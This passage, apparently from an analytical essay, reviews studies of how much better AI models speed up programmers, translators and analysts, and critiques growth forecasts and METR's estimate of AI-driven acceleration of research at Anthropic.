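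Task time fell by about 8% for each year of model progress. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 15%, so the true reduction could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

The 8% also combines the effect of having any model with the effect of having a newer one. Merali measured progress in months since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and counted the control group, which had no model, as month zero. Task time would therefore have appeared to fall with release date even if all 13 models had saved the same amount of time.

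A second analysis avoids the problem by leaving out the control group. It compares models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Ten times as much compute was associated with a 6% cut in task time, but the estimate is imprecise (p ≈ 0.31), with an interval from a 16% cut to a 6% increase. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that better models save more time. It can't show whether the savings are proportional to benchmark scores, because it ranks models by date and compute.

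The results on quality are clearer. For the analytical tasks, experts also graded answers that the models produced on their own. These grades rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute, and the strongest models averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.5 working alone and about 4.3 with a model, however strong the model was. For people with a model, the 95% confidence interval for the gain per tenfold increase in compute is about −0.33 to +0.27, well below the 0.51 for models alone.

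Participants improved on the work of weak models but handed in worse work than the strongest models produced alone. Merali suggests that people edit a strong draft down towards their own standard. The pay scheme doesn't explain the worse work, because the bonus started at grade 5, which an unedited answer from a top model would usually have reached. Participants may also have given the model incomplete instructions, as chat users did in RealHumanEval.

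Quality doesn't always level off like this. In an earlier experiment with the same title, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators work with one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in compute made them 12.3% faster (p = 0.001) and raised their grades by a quarter of a point. Translators who were slow on a first task without AI gained far more speed (21%) than those who were fast (5%). The benefit of a better model can thus depend heavily on the user, so figures from translators, or from RealHumanEval's computer science students, may not hold for everyone else.

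### Losing a better model for 19 days

Hua studied programmers doing their own work. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive forced the company to suspend access to it. The suspension lasted 19 days, and most users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8. The same people therefore lost a higher-scoring model and then got it back, for reasons unrelated to their work.

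Hua's main outcome was the share of pull requests merged into the project within a week. That share might have changed in June for other reasons, such as holidays, so Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Suppose the share fell by three percentage points among Fable 5 users during the suspension and by two in the control group. Hua would then attribute one point of the fall to losing Fable 5. The comparison is valid only if the two groups' merge rates would otherwise have changed in the same way, and the rates showed no sign of diverging before the release.

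Access to Fable 5 raised the share merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary model upgrades, comparing the week before each with the week after. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the share merged changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

We can learn little about speed from these results, because a developer who finished the same change in half the time wouldn't alter the merge rate. Fable 5 users were also already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged, so the rate could rise by only about seven points. They didn't use Fable 5 for every pull request. For those that did use it, Hua estimates an effect of +2.7 points, with an interval reaching +8.0, so the interval includes the largest possible increase. In a sample of these pull requests, authors merged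 95% themselves, mostly without anyone else's approval, so a merge shows only that the developer was satisfied.

The number of pull requests merged per week is a better test, because it has no ceiling and should rise if developers use saved time to write more code. After an upgrade it rose by 2.4% compared with developers who didn't switch, with an interval of −4.9% to +10.2%. Anthropic released new versions of Opus about every two months in this period, so at Merali's rate of 8% a year, each upgrade would cut task time by only 1.4%. The weekly counts are therefore consistent with both no gain and a gain of the size Merali found, although Hua presents the two studies as disagreeing.

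Other measures with room to improve didn't change much either. About three quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour both before and after the upgrades, and the share failing an automated check stayed near 19%. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work the older model could already do. If so, the extra benchmark problems a new model solves are of a kind that rarely comes up. Developers didn't seem to move on to harder tasks after an upgrade, although a week is a short time to change how they work. The data also cover an unusual slice of programming, since only about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code name the model in their description.

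### Trials that compare AI with no AI

METR's productivity trials, which are often cited alongside these studies, compare working with AI to working without it. Developers list tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allows or forbids AI on each one. This design can't show whether developers are more productive with a higher-scoring model than with a lower-scoring one.

In METR's first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) began a follow-up that August with 57 developers. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more).

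METR considers the follow-up unreliable evidence of the current effect. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Both problems remove cases where AI would have helped most, so the true speedup is probably larger than the estimates. Time records also became unreliable when people ran several agents at once.

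The first trial already had some task selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The change from a slowdown to a likely speedup is still informative, but models, tools and participants all changed between the trials, so it is unknown how much of the shift came from better models.

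### From a benchmark score to a forecast

A forecaster who starts from benchmark scores has to estimate how scores affect task time, how task time affects output, and how output affects economic growth or research progress.

Forecasting task time from benchmark scores requires an elasticity measured with people doing the kind of work being forecast. RealHumanEval's estimates are too imprecise to supply one. A long forecast also needs a measure of progress that can keep rising, and benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%. Merali avoids that limit by using release dates and compute, but this assumes that the next ten years of releases will resemble the last three.

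How much a programmer's output rises when a task gets faster depends on how much of their work that task makes up. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the week coding and a model cuts that time by 20%. This frees 8% of the week, enough to raise output by about 9% if the programmer fills it with equally valuable work. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. In this example, output could rise by at most 67%, even if coding took no time.

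The extra work may also be worth less. METR (2026) surveyed people about gains in speed and gains in value separately, because people with AI may take on tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. The GitHub data from Demirer, Musolff and Yang fit this concern, as agents increased code commits several times more than software releases. Gains in value can also exceed gains in speed, if AI makes more valuable tasks feasible.

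To get from output to economic growth, a forecaster needs to know how much of the economy consists of such tasks and how many firms will use AI for them. Merali makes the whole calculation, using a framework from the economist Daron Acemoglu:

growth over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × productivity boost × labour's share of costs.

The first and last terms are 19.9% and 57%. Merali calculates the boost by starting from an estimate that people with AI earned 81% more per minute than people without it, then cutting task time by 8% a year for five years to reach the midpoint of the decade. That gives a boost of 1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1, or 175%, and multiplying the three terms gives about 20%. This calculation assumes that using AI pays off on every exposed task.

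The 8% matters a great deal to this result, and so does the way the boost enters the formula:

| Yearly cut in task time | Productivity boost after five years | Growth by Merali's formula | Growth using cost savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 81% | 9% | 5% |
| 4% | 122% | 14% | 6% |
| 8% | 175% | 20% | 7% |
| 15% | 309% | 35% | 9% |

Merali's confidence interval for the yearly cut covers nearly the whole table. The table includes the last column because Acemoglu's framework uses the share of labour costs that AI saves. Producing 2.75 times as much per hour saves 64% of the labour cost of each unit, and no saving can exceed 100%. With the other two terms fixed, growth can't exceed 11%, so the published 20% is more than the framework allows. However, the framework is an approximation for small changes, and even the corrected figures are rough.

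The starting figure of 81% is also doubtful. It is the gain divided by $0.69 a minute, a baseline from the statistical model, but the control group averaged $0.98. The gain is 57% of that average, which lowers the 20% projection to about 16%.

Average earnings per minute can also rise a lot when people save little time overall. Suppose two $15 tasks take 10 and 40 minutes without AI, and 5 and 44 minutes with it. Average earnings per minute rise by 78%, while total time falls by only 2%. In Merali's experiment, access to any model cut average task time by 143 seconds out of about 1,600, or only 9%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With 9% instead of 81%, the same formula gives growth of about 8%. Merali's 2024 paper projected 6.9% from the translation results.

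### When the model works alone

Models can keep improving even when the people they assist gain little. In Merali's analytical tasks, the models' own answers kept getting better while the work people produced with them stayed the same. A forecaster who saw only the assisted results would have wrongly concluded that models had stopped improving.

These findings don't show that automation will be slow, either. A better model hardly shortens the time a person spends describing the task and checking the answer, but most of that time disappears at once if the model can do the job alone. Someone's task time might fall from 60 minutes to 45 over several generations of models, then drop to five minutes of review, with no sign of that drop in the earlier trend.

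A model working alone has to be more reliable, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes. Suppose a job has ten steps and one failure ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 35% of the time, if failures are independent. At 99%, it finishes 90% of the time. Someone who checks every step would barely notice the improvement, but it could determine whether they need to check at all. Benchmark scores measure unaided work, so they may be more informative about automation than about assistance, provided the test resembles the job, which is a demanding condition. The analytical tasks came with complete written instructions, and in METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

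### Faster research at one company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about 15 staff interviews. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

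A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of four to nine. Cotra's guess for today is a factor of about ten, because easy ideas run out sooner at a faster pace.

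That factor depends on Cotra's assumption of equal importance. To improve methods 2.5 times as fast, labour has to speed up about 6 times under that assumption, about 4 times if labour has 70% of the weight and about 21 times if it has 30%. All three speedups are far larger than the gains from switching chat models in RealHumanEval or Merali's experiment. The results can all be true, because Anthropic's researchers can hand whole experiments to agents and run many at once.

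METR's main published measure is an index of benchmark scores, so the doubling describes how fast scores rise but doesn't measure how much more useful work the models do elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on model capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, so most of their argument is compatible with METR's finding.

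METR and Kapoor and colleagues disagree about how far the acceleration can go. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. METR's evidence comes largely from well-specified tasks, where both sides agree that progress is fast.

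Kapoor and colleagues give an example from medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes three years and trials take seven, doubling the speed of discovery shortens the whole process by 15%. They treat this limit as a reason to ask how drug testing could become faster, since anyone who assumes in a forecast that trials will still take seven years is also predicting what regulators and hospitals will do.
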